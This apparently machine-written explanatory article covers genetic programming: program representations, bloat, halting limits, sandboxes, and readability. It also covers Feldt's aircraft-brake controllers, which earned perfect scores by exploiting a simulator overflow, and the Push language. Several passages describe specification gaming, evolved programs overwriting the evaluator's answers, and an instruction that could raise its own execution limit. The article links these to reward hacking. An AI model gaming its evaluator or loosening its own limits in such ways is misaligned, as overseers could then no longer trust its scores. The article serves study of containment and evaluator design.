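# Genetic programming: how the choice of language and virtual machine affects the safety and readability of evolved programs

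## How programs are evolved, and what the language and the virtual machine decide

Genetic programming produces computer programs by simulated evolution. A person states a task and a way of scoring attempts at it, and a computer breeds each new generation of programs from the attempts that scored best. The method belongs to evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques that work by variation and selection. In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) report more than 5,000 recorded uses, including curve fitting, circuit design, financial forecasting and the control of robots.

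In an ordinary run, nobody writes the programs or reads more than a handful of them. Whoever sets up the run chooses the programs' language and the machine, real or simulated, that executes them. Those two choices largely determine what an evolved program can access, and they strongly affect whether a person can understand it.

### The evolutionary loop

A run starts with random programs, which the computer assembles from a primitive set, the list of operations, variables and constants that the experimenter allows. The computer then executes each program, usually on several inputs (the fitness cases), and a fitness function turns the results into a number, such as the total difference between the program's outputs and the right answers. The code and data used to run a program and compute its fitness make up the evaluator.

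The computer then selects which programs become parents. In the most common method, tournament selection, it draws a few programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. Good programs therefore have more children, while middling ones still have some chance of becoming parents. Crossover builds a child by combining parts of two parents, and mutation builds one by making random changes to one parent. The children replace the old population, and the computer runs and scores them. The loop continues until a program is good enough or the maximum number of generations is reached.

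Poli and colleagues describe typical settings as a population of at least 500 and between ten and fifty generations, with crossover producing about 90% of the children and mutation around 1%. With 500 programs and 50 generations, the computer executes 25,000 programs. If each has 100 operations and is tested on 20 fitness cases, the computer performs 50 million operations. No one checks these programs before they run, so an experimenter has to assume that some program may eventually do anything the language permits.

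### A crossover worked by hand

Suppose the task is to find a formula for x² + x, and the evaluator tests each program at x = 0, 1 and 2, where the right answers are 0, 2 and 6. Genetic programming often uses notation that puts the operation first, as Lisp does, so `(* x x)` means x times x. Each formula is also a tree, in which each operation is a node and its arguments are the branches or leaves below it.

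| Program | Output at x = 0, 1, 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| `(* x x)` | 0, 1, 4 | 3 |
| `(+ x 1)` | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| `(+ x (* x x))` | 0, 2, 6 | 0 |

The first two programs are the parents, and both are wrong. Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and replaces the branch at one node with a copy of the branch at the other. If it replaces the leaf `1` in the second parent with the whole of the first, the child is `(+ x (* x x))`, which has no error.

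Producing this child took some luck. Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine possible exchanges, and only one gives this child. Others give `(+ x x)`, with an error of 2, or just `x`, with an error of 5. If the parents swap roles, two of the nine exchanges produce x(x + 1), written as `(* x (+ x 1))` or `(* (+ x 1) x)`, which also has an error of 0. The fitness function measures only a program's behaviour on three inputs, so readability doesn't affect the score.

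### Six ways to store a program

A program's representation is the form in which the computer stores and varies it. The table shows the same formula in the main representations, including trees.

| Representation | What the computer stores | x² + x in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Operations, with their arguments as branches | `(+ x (* x x))` |
| Linear list | Instructions that run in order and pass values through registers, which are numbered storage cells | `R1 = x * x; R1 = R1 + x` |
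| Graph (Cartesian) | Numbered nodes, each with an operation and the sources of its inputs, so that several nodes can reuse one result | `node 1: x * x; node 2: node 1 + x` |
| Grammar-derived code | Integers that choose among the rules of a grammar | `0 2 1 2 2` |
| Stack language | Values and operations in sequence; an operation takes its arguments from the top of a stack and puts its result back there | `x x x * +` |
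| Source text | A program in an ordinary language such as C or Python | `return x*x + x` |

In a grammar-based system, each integer in a list selects a rule for building the program. For example, rule 0 might replace an expression with a sum of two expressions, rule 1 with a product of two expressions, and rule 2 with `x`. If each rule is applied to the leftmost unfinished expression, the integers 0 2 1 2 2 produce `x + x*x`. If a mutation changes the second integer from 2 to 0, the result is `x*x` followed by two unfinished expressions, because the integers run out. Withall, Hinde and Stone, in *An Improved Representation For Evolving Programs*, consider this sensitivity the main drawback of such systems, because one early change can redirect the whole path through the grammar and produce a child that hardly resembles its parent. The benefit is that a grammar can describe a subset of almost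 any programming language, so the output can be code that a programmer already knows how to read.

The earliest work used lists of instructions. In 1958, Friedberg had a computer search for short machine-language programs that did simple calculations, such as adding the numbers in two memory locations. His papers never use the word "evolution", though Withall and colleagues think the intent was plain. In 1985, Cramer evolved small functions that multiply two numbers. He first stored each program as a list of integers, and any such list decoded into a well-formed program. But some of the programs looped forever, and a small change to the list could alter the meaning of everything around it. He then moved to trees, where crossover could swap a complete branch and leave the rest of the program intact.

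John Koza made trees the standard way to represent programs, first in a 1989 paper and then in the 1992 book that popularised the field. He evolved programs in Lisp, where code is already a tree written as a line of text. Linear lists came back in the 1990s, partly because processors execute lists of instructions. Evolved machine code runs without an interpreter, which Poli and colleagues estimate makes it faster by several orders of magnitude.

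Most genetic programming since Koza has avoided full programming languages. The experimenter usually picks a small vocabulary that suits the problem, such as arithmetic for fitting a curve. The *Field Guide* gives the example of a floor-cleaning robot whose vocabulary is `move`, `turn` and `swish-the-mop`. A program built only from arithmetic cannot delete a file, however long it is, because its language has no instruction that acts on files.

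### Closure, introns and bloat

Crossover combines pieces of existing programs without checking whether they make sense together. For the resulting programs to run, the language needs closure, which means that every operation accepts any value another operation can give it. Poli and colleagues divide closure into type consistency and evaluation safety. Type consistency means that all operations take and return the same kind of value, so any branch fits in any position. Evaluation safety means that no operation can fail while the program runs.

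Ordinary division breaks the second requirement, since division by zero is an error. The usual remedy is a protected version, often written `%`, that returns 1 whenever the divisor is 0. A robot's `move ahead` instruction can similarly do nothing when the robot faces a wall or a precipice. These guards are part of the operations themselves, so rearranging the program cannot remove them. However, they make programs harder to read. `(% 5 x)` looks like ordinary division and equals 5 when x = 1, but it equals 1 when x = 0, which only a reader who knows the convention would expect.

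Some systems do without closure. They can track types and allow crossover to exchange only branches of the same type, or they can let programs fail and give them a lower score. The second approach works poorly if most random programs fail, because nearly all the population then has the same low score and selection has few differences to act on.

Even when every program runs, much of its code may do nothing. For example, the solution above could grow into `(+ (+ x (* x x)) (* 0 S))`, where S is a branch of any size, and the output would still be x² + x. Code that has no effect on a program's output is called an intron, a term borrowed from genetics. Here, crossover can replace part of S with anything and the child still gets a perfect score, whereas a random change to the working part will probably make the output wrong.

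Bloat is the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness. According to the removal bias theory, one of the explanations Poli and colleagues review, inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, in branches smaller than average. When crossover replaces such a branch with one of average size, the child keeps its parent's fitness but is larger. A second theory holds that above a certain size, the distribution of fitness hardly changes with length. Because there are far more long programs than short ones, a search that drifts will mostly find long ones. According to the crossover bias theory, crossover produces many programs that are too small to solve anything. Selection discards them, so the average size of the survivors rises. In 2008, no single theory explained all the observations.

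Left alone, the process can produce very large programs. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let trees evolve for up to 100,000 generations on the 6-multiplexer, a function with a 64-row truth table in which two input bits select which of four others to output. Some of the trees grew past 100 million nodes. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, later ran up to a million generations on a curve-fitting problem, and crossover produced programs of almost 400 million instructions. Each operation in such a program is as simple as those in `(+ x (* x x))`, but no one could read the whole program.

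Experimenters limit bloat in several ways. Under parsimony pressure, the evaluator subtracts a penalty for length, so a program with raw fitness f and size ℓ scores f − cℓ. If the constant c is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, evolution converges on tiny, useless ones. Experimenters can also set a hard size limit, but many systems then replace an oversized child with a copy of its parent in the next generation. Parents close to the limit have the most oversized children, so they get the most copies, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. In linear programs, software can also remove dead instructions before anyone reads the code.

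### Programs that never stop

A formula such as `(+ x (* x x))` finishes after about as many steps as it has nodes, but a program with loops or jumps may never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. An evaluator therefore cannot filter out all the endless programs beforehand, and a single one would stall the entire run.

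The remedy is an execution limit, a cap on the instructions, time or memory that a program may use before the evaluator stops it. Teller's PADO system of 1996 ran each program's main loop for a fixed time, then stopped it and averaged the outputs up to that point, giving more weight to later ones. Orlov and Sipper, who evolve bytecode for the Java virtual machine, add instructions to it that prevent infinite loops and recursion. Any such cap stops programs that would have finished a moment later as well as those caught in a loop, so the choice of cap also affects which programs survive.

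Langdon and Poli studied how often a random program would need stopping, using T7, a simulated computer simple enough to analyse mathematically. They derived T7 from an existing minimal design called F-4 in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes* (2005). It has seven instructions: an addition, an unconditional jump, a conditional branch and four kinds of copying. These make it Turing complete, meaning that with unlimited memory it could carry out any computation. T7 has no stop instruction, so a program halts by running off its own end.

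Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, simulated random programs of increasing length on a T7 with finite memory to test convergence results proved for an idealised machine. They found that the share of programs that halted fell towards zero as length increased, and concluded that at most a vanishingly small fraction of such programs could be usable solutions. To study lengths that would be slow to simulate, Poli and Langdon (2006), in *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, built a probabilistic model in which each step depends only on the current state. The model fitted the measured data closely and extended to programs of millions of instructions.

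A random T7 program of L instructions halts with probability of order 1/√L, and one that halts executes on the order of √L instructions first. Ignoring constant factors, about one program in a hundred halts at a length of 10,000 instructions, and about one in a thousand at a length of a million.

A rough argument, much simpler than the published model, gives the same two figures. It assumes that every jump lands on a random instruction. After k steps, the chance that the next jump lands on an instruction already executed is about k/L. The sum of these chances over the run becomes large once k reaches about √L, after which the program is probably in a loop. Each jump also has a chance of order 1/L of landing close enough to the end for the program to run off it and halt. The program has about √L opportunities to do this before it loops, so its total chance of halting is about √L × 1/L, or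 1/√L.

The second figure also matters for readability. When a random T7 program of a million instructions halts, it has executed only about a thousand of them, so nearly all of its text had no effect on the result.

These numbers describe T7 and should not be assumed to hold for other languages. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) notes that the choice of language is very important for questions of quantity, and that it is easy to imagine a universal language in which most programs halt, or most hang, for some trivial reason. The numbers also describe random programs. An evolved population should contain fewer programs that never return an answer, because selection removes them, though crossover and mutation keep producing more. Any language with unrestricted loops still needs a cap.

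### The virtual machine, the sandbox and the evaluator

In genetic programming, a virtual machine is a computer defined in software, with its own instructions and memory, that runs the evolved programs. The simplest kind is an interpreter that walks through a tree and computes the value of each node. Tierra, Tom Ray's 1990 system for evolving programs that copy themselves, uses a more elaborate one. According to *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998), C code generates a virtual parallel computer with its own memory, where the evolving programs run. The real machine that runs the virtual one, with its files and network connection, is called the host.

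The instruction set also affects whether evolution can improve programs. According to its documentation, Tierra's machine code still works often enough after random changes for selection to improve it. In *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, Bryson and Ofria (2013) tested programs with different virtual instruction sets in seven computational environments to find a good general-purpose design.

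A sandbox is a restricted environment on the host, such as a container without network access, in which ordinary code runs. Python code in a sandbox can contain an instruction to open a network connection, but the operating system refuses the request. A virtual machine for arithmetic has no such instruction. A sandbox fails when someone grants it a permission it should not have or the operating system has a flaw, whereas a virtual machine fails through a bug in its own code, such as a missing check on memory addresses that lets a simulated write reach the host's real memory. Usage outside the field blurs the distinction, because "virtual machine" is also the everyday name for software that imitates a complete PC, which people often use as a sandbox.

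Both arrangements serve containment, which means keeping an evolved program from affecting anything outside the experiment. Even perfect containment does not guarantee the integrity of the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example keeps the right answers 0, 2 and 6 in memory that the evolved programs can write to. A program that overwrites all three with zeros and then returns zero has a total error of zero, but that score is worthless. A stronger sandbox would not help, since the answers are inside it with the program. Putting the answers where programs cannot write would help, but it would not stop a program from filling the host's disk.

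A high score can mislead even without tampering. The formula x³ − 2x² + 3x also gives 0, 2 and 6 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so it earns a perfect score, but at x = 3 it gives 18, where x² + x gives 12. Specification gaming means scoring well on the fitness function without doing what its author wanted. The evaluator worked as written, and the fault was in testing only three points. Testing more points would fix this case, but programs could still overwrite the answers.

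Small details of the virtual machine determine what a program can change. Poli and colleagues advise write-protecting the registers that hold a program's inputs, because evolved programs, especially in early generations, tend to overwrite them before using them. This happens by accident, since random instructions write to random places, and the only lasting protection is to make those writes impossible.

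### Evidence about surprises

For years, much of what researchers know about unexpected results in this field spread by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to mailing lists for researchers who work with evolution in computers, received 90 submissions and published 32, which represent the work of more than 50 people. Those who submitted a chosen story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand, and the paper describes the collection as fact-checked. The collection extends beyond genetic programming to simulated creatures and robot controllers.

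The stories fall into four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what its author intended. In the second, evolution exploited a bug in the software or hardware. In the third, it produced solutions better than the researchers had thought possible, and in the fourth, results that resemble living nature. Lehman and colleagues connect the misspecified fitness functions to what AI safety researchers call reward hacking, in which a learning system collects its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

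The collection's first-hand accounts show that a program can get a score it didn't deserve, and usually how, but not how often this happens. The organisers chose the stories as "greatest hits", nobody counted the uneventful runs, and the paper leaves it to future surveys to measure how often researchers are surprised. Surprise also depends on what the experimenter expected, and the paper warns that a result may look obvious to a reader who already knows the explanation. Published research is little help in estimating the rate, because papers conventionally report the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts before it. A count of surprises in the literature would probably be too low, and someone who read only the anecdotes might guess far too high.

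Evolved programs range from formulas a few symbols long to agents that edit source code, but the same three questions apply to all of them. Can a program access only its own variables, or also its neighbours' memory, the evaluator or the host? Can a person read it, and with how much work and what tools? What did it do that the people who set up the run did not expect?

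## Expression trees: programs that can only calculate

Most genetic programming systems store programs as Koza's Lisp-style trees. A tree of pure arithmetic takes in numbers and returns a number, so it is about as confined as a program can be. One of its main uses is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements without fixing the formula's shape beforehand.

### How a tree runs

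The primitive set of a tree system consists of a function set and a terminal set. The function set contains the operations that take arguments, such as `+` or `max`, which sit at the internal nodes. The terminal set contains the leaves: input variables, constants, and functions without arguments, such as one that returns a robot's distance to the nearest wall. Many systems also include a terminal that becomes a random number when it enters a tree and keeps that value for the rest of the run.

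Poli and colleagues give the example `(max (+ x x) (+ x (* 3 y)))`. The interpreter starts at `max`, which needs two values, and works down the branches to get them. If x = 2 and y = 1, the left branch gives 4 and the right gives 5, so the tree returns 5. The interpreter visits each of the tree's nine nodes once. No branch leads back to a higher node, so the calculation always ends.

An expression tree that can only calculate cannot open a file or write to a memory address because its primitive set has no functions for doing so. The tree structure alone does not provide this protection. Poli and colleagues list `FOR` and `REPEAT` among the functions people have used, and some primitives have side effects, such as printing, changing shared data or driving a motor. A tree with an unrestricted loop may never finish, and one with a function that writes to disk can damage the host.

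Even pure arithmetic uses the host's time and memory, so experimenters usually cap the size or depth of trees. A cap on depth alone can still allow very large trees. If every function takes two arguments, a tree with 19 levels below the root can hold 1,048,575 nodes.

A small vocabulary also limits which problems a tree can solve. A primitive set is sufficient if some combination of its members solves the problem. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, x and a few whole numbers can only approximate eˣ, so they are not sufficient for it. According to Poli and colleagues, a few unnecessary functions seldom slow the search much, so experimenters can add some as a precaution. Each added function needs its own check for errors and side effects.

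### Closure, types and grammars

Closure is simplest when every value is a number, but the condition of an `if` should be true or false. One solution is to treat negative numbers as false and all others as true. Another is an `if` with four numerical arguments, which returns the third if the first is less than the second, and the fourth otherwise.

Automatic conversion can mislead a reader. Under the rule above, `(if (* x x) a b)` always returns `a`, because the square of a real number is never negative. The expression appears to choose between `a` and `b`, but `b` is an intron. Poli and colleagues also warn that these conversions can bias the search in unexpected ways.

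David Montana's strongly typed genetic programming, published in 1995, gives a type to every terminal, argument and return value. The comparison `<` takes two numbers and returns a truth value, and `if` accepts only a truth value as its condition. The system builds only trees whose types match, and crossover and mutation preserve the match.

Grammatical evolution, which Conor Ryan, JJ Collins and Michael O'Neill introduced in 1998, can achieve the same through the grammar whose rules its integers select. A small grammar might look like this, with the permitted replacements for each term on the right:

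```
number    ::= x | 3 | number + number
            | if condition then number else number
condition ::= number < number | condition and condition
```

No sequence of choices can put a number where a condition belongs. A finished program might be `if x < 3 then x + x else 3`, which readers can understand without learning a special convention.

Types and grammars alone do not prevent errors during a calculation. Dividing one number by another is correctly typed even when the divisor is zero, so these systems still need a rule for division by zero.

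### The false value in protected division

Poli and colleagues explain that returning 1 for a zero divisor, as protected division (`%`) does, gives evolution an easy way to make the constant 1, as `(% x x)`, just as `(- x x)` makes 0. The convention does more harm in a formula such as 1/(x − 3), stored as `(% 1 (- x 3))`:

| x | x − 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.999 | −0.001 | −1000 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
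| 3.001 | 0.001 | 1000 |

The real formula has no value at x = 3. The protected version returns a small, plausible number there, with no sign that it is false, even though the outputs just on either side are enormous. If the evaluator tests the tree only at x = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the outputs are about −0.33, −0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5. These look ordinary, so the spike goes unnoticed until someone uses the finished model near 3.

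Protected division also breaks some rules of algebra. The expression (x − 3) × 1/(x − 3) normally cancels to 1, but with protected division it returns 0 at x = 3, because the program multiplies 0 by the substitute value of 1. A person or program that cancels the terms therefore changes the result at that point.

In *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (2003), Maarten Keijzer criticised protected operators because they stop an expression from crashing but do not make it reliable on inputs outside the training data. He proposed using the ranges of the inputs to calculate the range of values each branch can take, and rejecting any tree in which an operation might be undefined.

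If x lies between 0 and 10, for example, x − 3 lies between −3 and 7. That range includes 0, so the system rejects 1/(x − 3). If x lies between 4 and 10, x − 3 lies between 1 and 7, and the formula is safe. The check covers every point in the range, including those that no fitness case tests.

The method can also reject good formulas. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For x between −10 and 10, it calculates that `x * x` lies between −100 and 100, although a square cannot be negative. It would therefore reject 1/(x² + 1), even though the divisor is never less than 1. The guarantee also does not cover inputs outside the stated range.

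### Can people read the result?

Researchers often present evolved formulas as an interpretable alternative to neural networks, since anyone can inspect the operations. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) describes evolved rules for factory scheduling, which use quantities such as waiting time and machine workload to set priorities for jobs. It reports that the most effective rules are often large and deeply nested, so people struggle to follow the logic even though they can inspect every operation.

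An algebra program can easily remove some of the clutter by deleting a branch that is multiplied by 0 or replacing `(- x x)` with 0. Other introns take more knowledge to find. In the four-argument `if`, the condition x² < −1 never holds, but the software needs a rule that squares are not negative before it can delete the branch that depends on that condition.

A branch may also be inactive on the data used for scoring but run on other inputs. Suppose a rule tests whether x < 100, and every fitness case has an x below 100. The other branch never affects the score, so selection does not remove bad code from it. That code first runs when a real input reaches 100. Deleting the branch changes the program's behaviour outside the tested range, but keeping it leaves untested code in the model. A reader therefore needs to know which inputs the evaluator used as well as the formula.

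Penalizing size discourages clutter during evolution, but Xu and colleagues warn that strong size control can reduce the variety in the population and discard useful parts too early. They describe a trade-off between simplicity and performance. They also consider simple priority scores or weighted sums much easier for practitioners to adopt and trust than nested expressions.

SRBench, a benchmark that La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, compares symbolic regression methods on accuracy and size. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that the original version tested 14 symbolic methods and seven conventional machine-learning models. It included 122 "black-box" datasets, which are supplied without a correct formula. Another 130 problems have a known formula, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), so the benchmark can check whether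 a method recovers it.

SRBench lets each method report its own measure of formula complexity, which *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* considers unsuitable for comparing methods. The paper instead counts the nodes that remain after SymPy, an algebra library for Python, has simplified the formula. This applies the same measure to every method and removes some of the redundant nodes that bloat adds.

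A node count is still only a rough guide to readability. The formulas `x + x*x` and `sin(exp(x*x))` both have five nodes. Most people could sketch the first, but the second oscillates faster and faster as x moves away from zero, and its value at x = 3 is hard to guess even roughly. Node counts also don't reflect whether the variables mean anything to the reader.

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench and examined the trade-offs between accuracy, complexity and energy use. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* describes an expanded design with 25 algorithms, 30 independent runs and 24 datasets. One of its two tracks contains black-box data, and the other contains problems from physical laws and observed regularities. Repeated runs are important because evolution is random, and one lucky run could make a method look better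 than it is.

Software can measure accuracy, node count and energy use without anyone reading a formula. A direct test of readability would show people the formula and ask them to predict its output for a new input, or to find an input that reverses its decision. Their errors and response times would show how well they understood it.

EvoSpeak is meant to make evolved rules understandable even when they are large. A language model first analyzes successful rules from earlier runs and helps create the starting population. Ordinary genetic programming then does the search, and afterwards the language model turns the final tree into a plain-language report. The language model isn't used during the search because querying it for every new program would take too much computation.

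Xu and colleagues argue that these reports improve transparency and trust. But a fluent report can incorrectly describe the tree, which is what the factory actually runs. A language model that treated `%` as ordinary division would describe `(% 1 (- x 3))` correctly for every x except 3. Researchers could test a report by having people predict the rule's decisions from the report alone, then comparing those predictions with what the tree does.

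### Feldt's aircraft brakes

In 1997, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to evolve software that would stop aircraft as they landed. Each aircraft catches a cable connected to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. Too little pressure lets the aircraft run past the end of the tape, while too much can injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.

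The controllers were expression trees, which *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes as function trees interpreted by a Java system called GPSys. A controller ran once for every 10 metres of cable and calculated the pressure for the next 10 metres from measurements such as the length of cable already rolled out and the drum's speed of rotation. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) reports that all controllers could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Some runs also allowed conditions, sines, exponentials or subroutines. None of these operations acts on files or on the simulator's code.

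A simulator calculated where the aircraft stopped and what forces it experienced. The fitness function then added penalties for failing any of four requirements:

- The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, as close as possible to a target distance.
- The force on the cable or tape could not exceed 360 kilonewtons.
- The deceleration could not exceed 2.8 g, or 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity, to protect the pilot.
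- The force on the aircraft could not exceed its structural limit.

A perfect controller had a total penalty of zero. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but it almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, report that he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The controllers were creating forces at the aircraft's hook so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the result as zero. It then calculated no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score to braking that would have been disastrous in reality.

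An overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space that holds it. An unsigned 32-bit integer, for example, can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. Multiplying 65,536 by itself gives one more than that, and a computer that keeps only the lowest 32 bits stores 0. Poli and colleagues warn that many programming languages let integers wrap around this way without reporting an error.

The exact fault in Feldt's simulator is less certain. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point arithmetic turns a result that is too large into infinity, not zero. They also place the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's papers describe a runway. Their account appeared about two decades after the experiment, so small errors would not be surprising. The central claim, that an excessive force became zero and earned a perfect score, comes from Feldt himself.

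The evaluator could have exposed the fault by comparing the kinetic energy each aircraft lost with the work done by the brakes, and rejecting any landing where the two did not match. The published specification covers aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. Ignoring air resistance and other friction, stopping an aircraft with the maximum energy within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, so a simulated landing that stops it with no force is impossible.

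The evaluator should have limited the pressure to what a real brake could deliver and checked its own calculations for overflow. Restricting the controllers' language further would have done little, since repeated multiplication alone can produce enormous numbers. Protected arithmetic would not have solved the problem either, because the error occurred in the simulator after the tree had returned its answer.

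The task was much harder in the 1998 paper. Feldt ran the system 80 times, with 1,000 programs over 200 generations and 25 test landings per program, or about five million simulated landings in each run. He then tested the best controller from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these failed 392 times and the worst 3,609 times, and the average was about 1,299. These results suggest that the loophole no longer dominated the scores. But the 10,000 tests used the simulator too, so running more tests could not by itself rule out a fault in the physics. Feldt wrote that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure".

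The controllers were also hard to understand. Their trees averaged 100 nodes and ranged from 17 to 459, and Feldt considered evolved programs generally difficult to read and impossible to debug in the ordinary sense. He found no correlation between a tree's size and its number of failures.

Feldt learned more from the controllers' behaviour than from their code. He plotted their failures by the mass and speed of the aircraft. Light, fast aircraft often decelerated too sharply, which suggested that the controllers did not properly account for mass. For heavy, fast aircraft, some controllers did not brake hard enough at the start and ran out of tape. A flat chart could show the whole pattern because only two quantities varied. Feldt expected problems with many inputs to be much harder to test and display.

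The same method depends on a correct simulator. In a larger set of 400 controllers, none exceeded the permitted cable force, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. That suggestion is useful only if the recorded forces were correct. If an overflow had turned large forces into zeros, the chart would still have shown every controller within the limit.

Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, doubted that people would trust software they could not understand. He acknowledged that people rely on such software every day, but in many cases at least someone understands it. For dependable software, he ruled out using evolved programs directly unless developers severely restricted which parts of the system the programs could affect. Keeping an evolved brake controller away from files and memory is not enough, because the one number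 it returns sets the brakes.

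## Push: a language in which every program runs

An expression tree like those in Feldt's brake controllers takes numbers and returns a number. Most software also handles text, lists and truth values, and repeats steps until a condition holds. Lee Spector of Hampshire College designed the Push language so that evolution could build programs of this kind without producing invalid ones. *Push 3.0 Programming Language Description* (Spector, Perry and colleagues, 2004) defines a program as an instruction, a literal (a constant such as `3` or `TRUE`), or a list of programs in parentheses. That is the whole syntax, so any sequence of instructions and literals is valid as long as the parentheses balance.

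Strongly typed genetic programming handles several kinds of data by restricting which branches crossover may exchange. In *Evolution of Expressive Programs*, Spector describes Push as the opposite approach, which uses stacks to direct the data and keeps the syntax minimal. He also warns that even if a language can express a computation, a person or an evolutionary process may not find a correct program for it.

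### A program traced step by step

Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, including integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a decimal point), truth values and code. An instruction takes its arguments from the top of the relevant stacks and puts its result on the stack for the result's type. If an argument is missing, the instruction does nothing.

Another stack, called EXEC, holds the code waiting to run. The interpreter puts the program there, then repeatedly removes the top item. If the item is an instruction, the interpreter runs it. If it is a literal, the interpreter moves it to the stack for its type. If it is a list, the interpreter puts its contents back on EXEC in their original order. The program ends when EXEC is empty.

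Spector and colleagues give this deliberately scrambled example:

`( 5 1.23 INTEGER.+ ( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.* )`

Each row below shows the stacks after the interpreter has processed one item. The leftmost item in the EXEC column runs next, and the rightmost item in each data stack is the top.

| Item | EXEC | INTEGER | FLOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | `5 1.23 INTEGER.+ ( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.*` | | |
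| `5` | `1.23 INTEGER.+ ( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.*` | 5 | |
| `1.23` | `INTEGER.+ ( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.*` | 5 | 1.23 |
| `INTEGER.+` (skipped) | `( 4 ) INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.*` | 5 | 1.23 |
| `( 4 )` | `4 INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.*` | 5 | 1.23 |
| `4` | `INTEGER.- 5.67 FLOAT.*` | 5, 4 | 1.23 |
| `INTEGER.-` | `5.67 FLOAT.*` | 1 | 1.23 |
| `5.67` | `FLOAT.*` | 1 | 1.23, 5.67 |
| `FLOAT.*` | | 1 | 6.9741 |

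`INTEGER.+` takes two integers, but the integer stack holds only one, so the interpreter skips the instruction. It can't use 1.23 because that number is on a different stack. Keeping types on separate stacks gives Push type consistency without any rules about which piece of code may go where.

The skipped instruction is an intron only under these conditions. If the integer stack already holds a 7 when the program starts, `INTEGER.+` adds 7 and 5, and the final integer is 8 instead of 1. A mutation that leaves one extra number on a stack can therefore activate an instruction much later in the program. A reader cannot tell whether an instruction matters without knowing what is on the stacks when it runs.

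The interpreter also skips division by zero, so when x = 3, a Push program for 1/(x − 3) leaves both 1 and 0 on the floating-point stack. An evaluator that reads the top of the stack gets 0, whereas protected division would have returned 1. In either case, the evaluator can't tell from the value that the calculation failed.

### Loops, recursion and execution limits

Push programs can also manipulate code as data. `CODE.QUOTE` puts the next piece of code on the CODE stack without running it. Other instructions can then copy, cut or combine that code, and `CODE.DO` executes it. Instructions can change the EXEC stack directly too. `EXEC.DUP`, for example, duplicates the next item so that it runs twice. Evolution can build loops and subroutines from these operations, although Push also has ready-made loop instructions.

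Spector and colleagues use one of them to compute a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n:

`( 1 INTEGER.MAX 1 EXEC.DO*RANGE INTEGER.* )`

With 3 on the integer stack, `EXEC.DO*RANGE` counts down from 3 to 1. At each step it puts the current number on the stack and runs `INTEGER.*`. The first multiplication does nothing because the stack holds only the 3. The second multiplies 3 by 2, and the third multiplies 6 by 1, which gives the right answer, 6.

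People wrote this program, yet it depends on a skipped instruction and an otherwise empty stack. If a 10 is underneath the 3, the first multiplication runs and the result is 60. The code is only a few words long, but a reader cannot see either condition from the text alone.

The freedom to manipulate code also makes it easy to write programs that never stop. `( EXEC.Y ( ) )` is one of the shortest. `EXEC.Y` places a new copy of the loop beneath the empty list. The empty list does nothing, so the copy runs next and does the same. Programs can also double a piece of code repeatedly, and thirty doublings turn one instruction into more than a billion.

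Spector and colleagues therefore require interpreters to enforce limits. Their sample configuration sets the execution limit to 1,000 and the maximum program size to 100 points, where each instruction, literal and pair of parentheses counts as one point. These limits help make it safe to run every valid program.

### What a program can reach

A Push program can act only through instructions that its interpreter implements. The standard instructions do arithmetic and logic, compare values, define names, and move or edit items on the stacks. None opens a file or a network connection. If the word `DELETE-FILE` appeared in a program, the interpreter would treat it as an undefined name and put it on the NAME stack, where it would do nothing.

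Push also has no instruction that takes a host memory address. `YANK` retrieves an item from a chosen depth in a stack, but the interpreter treats a negative depth as the top and one that is too large as the bottom. If the interpreter implements this rule correctly, a program cannot use an out-of-range depth to read beyond the stack.

The person who installs Push can add more powerful instructions. Spector and colleagues embedded a Push interpreter in the BREVE simulation environment, where users can write new Push instructions in BREVE's scripting language. An instruction added this way could let evolved programs do anything the surrounding software can do.

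Built-in instructions whose names begin with `ENV.` change the interpreter's settings, including its execution limit. They are meant for configuration, and Spector and colleagues call their use in random code "possible but probably not advisable". An evolved program that could use `ENV.EVALPUSH-LIMIT` might raise the limit meant to stop it.

### Testing Push on programming exercises

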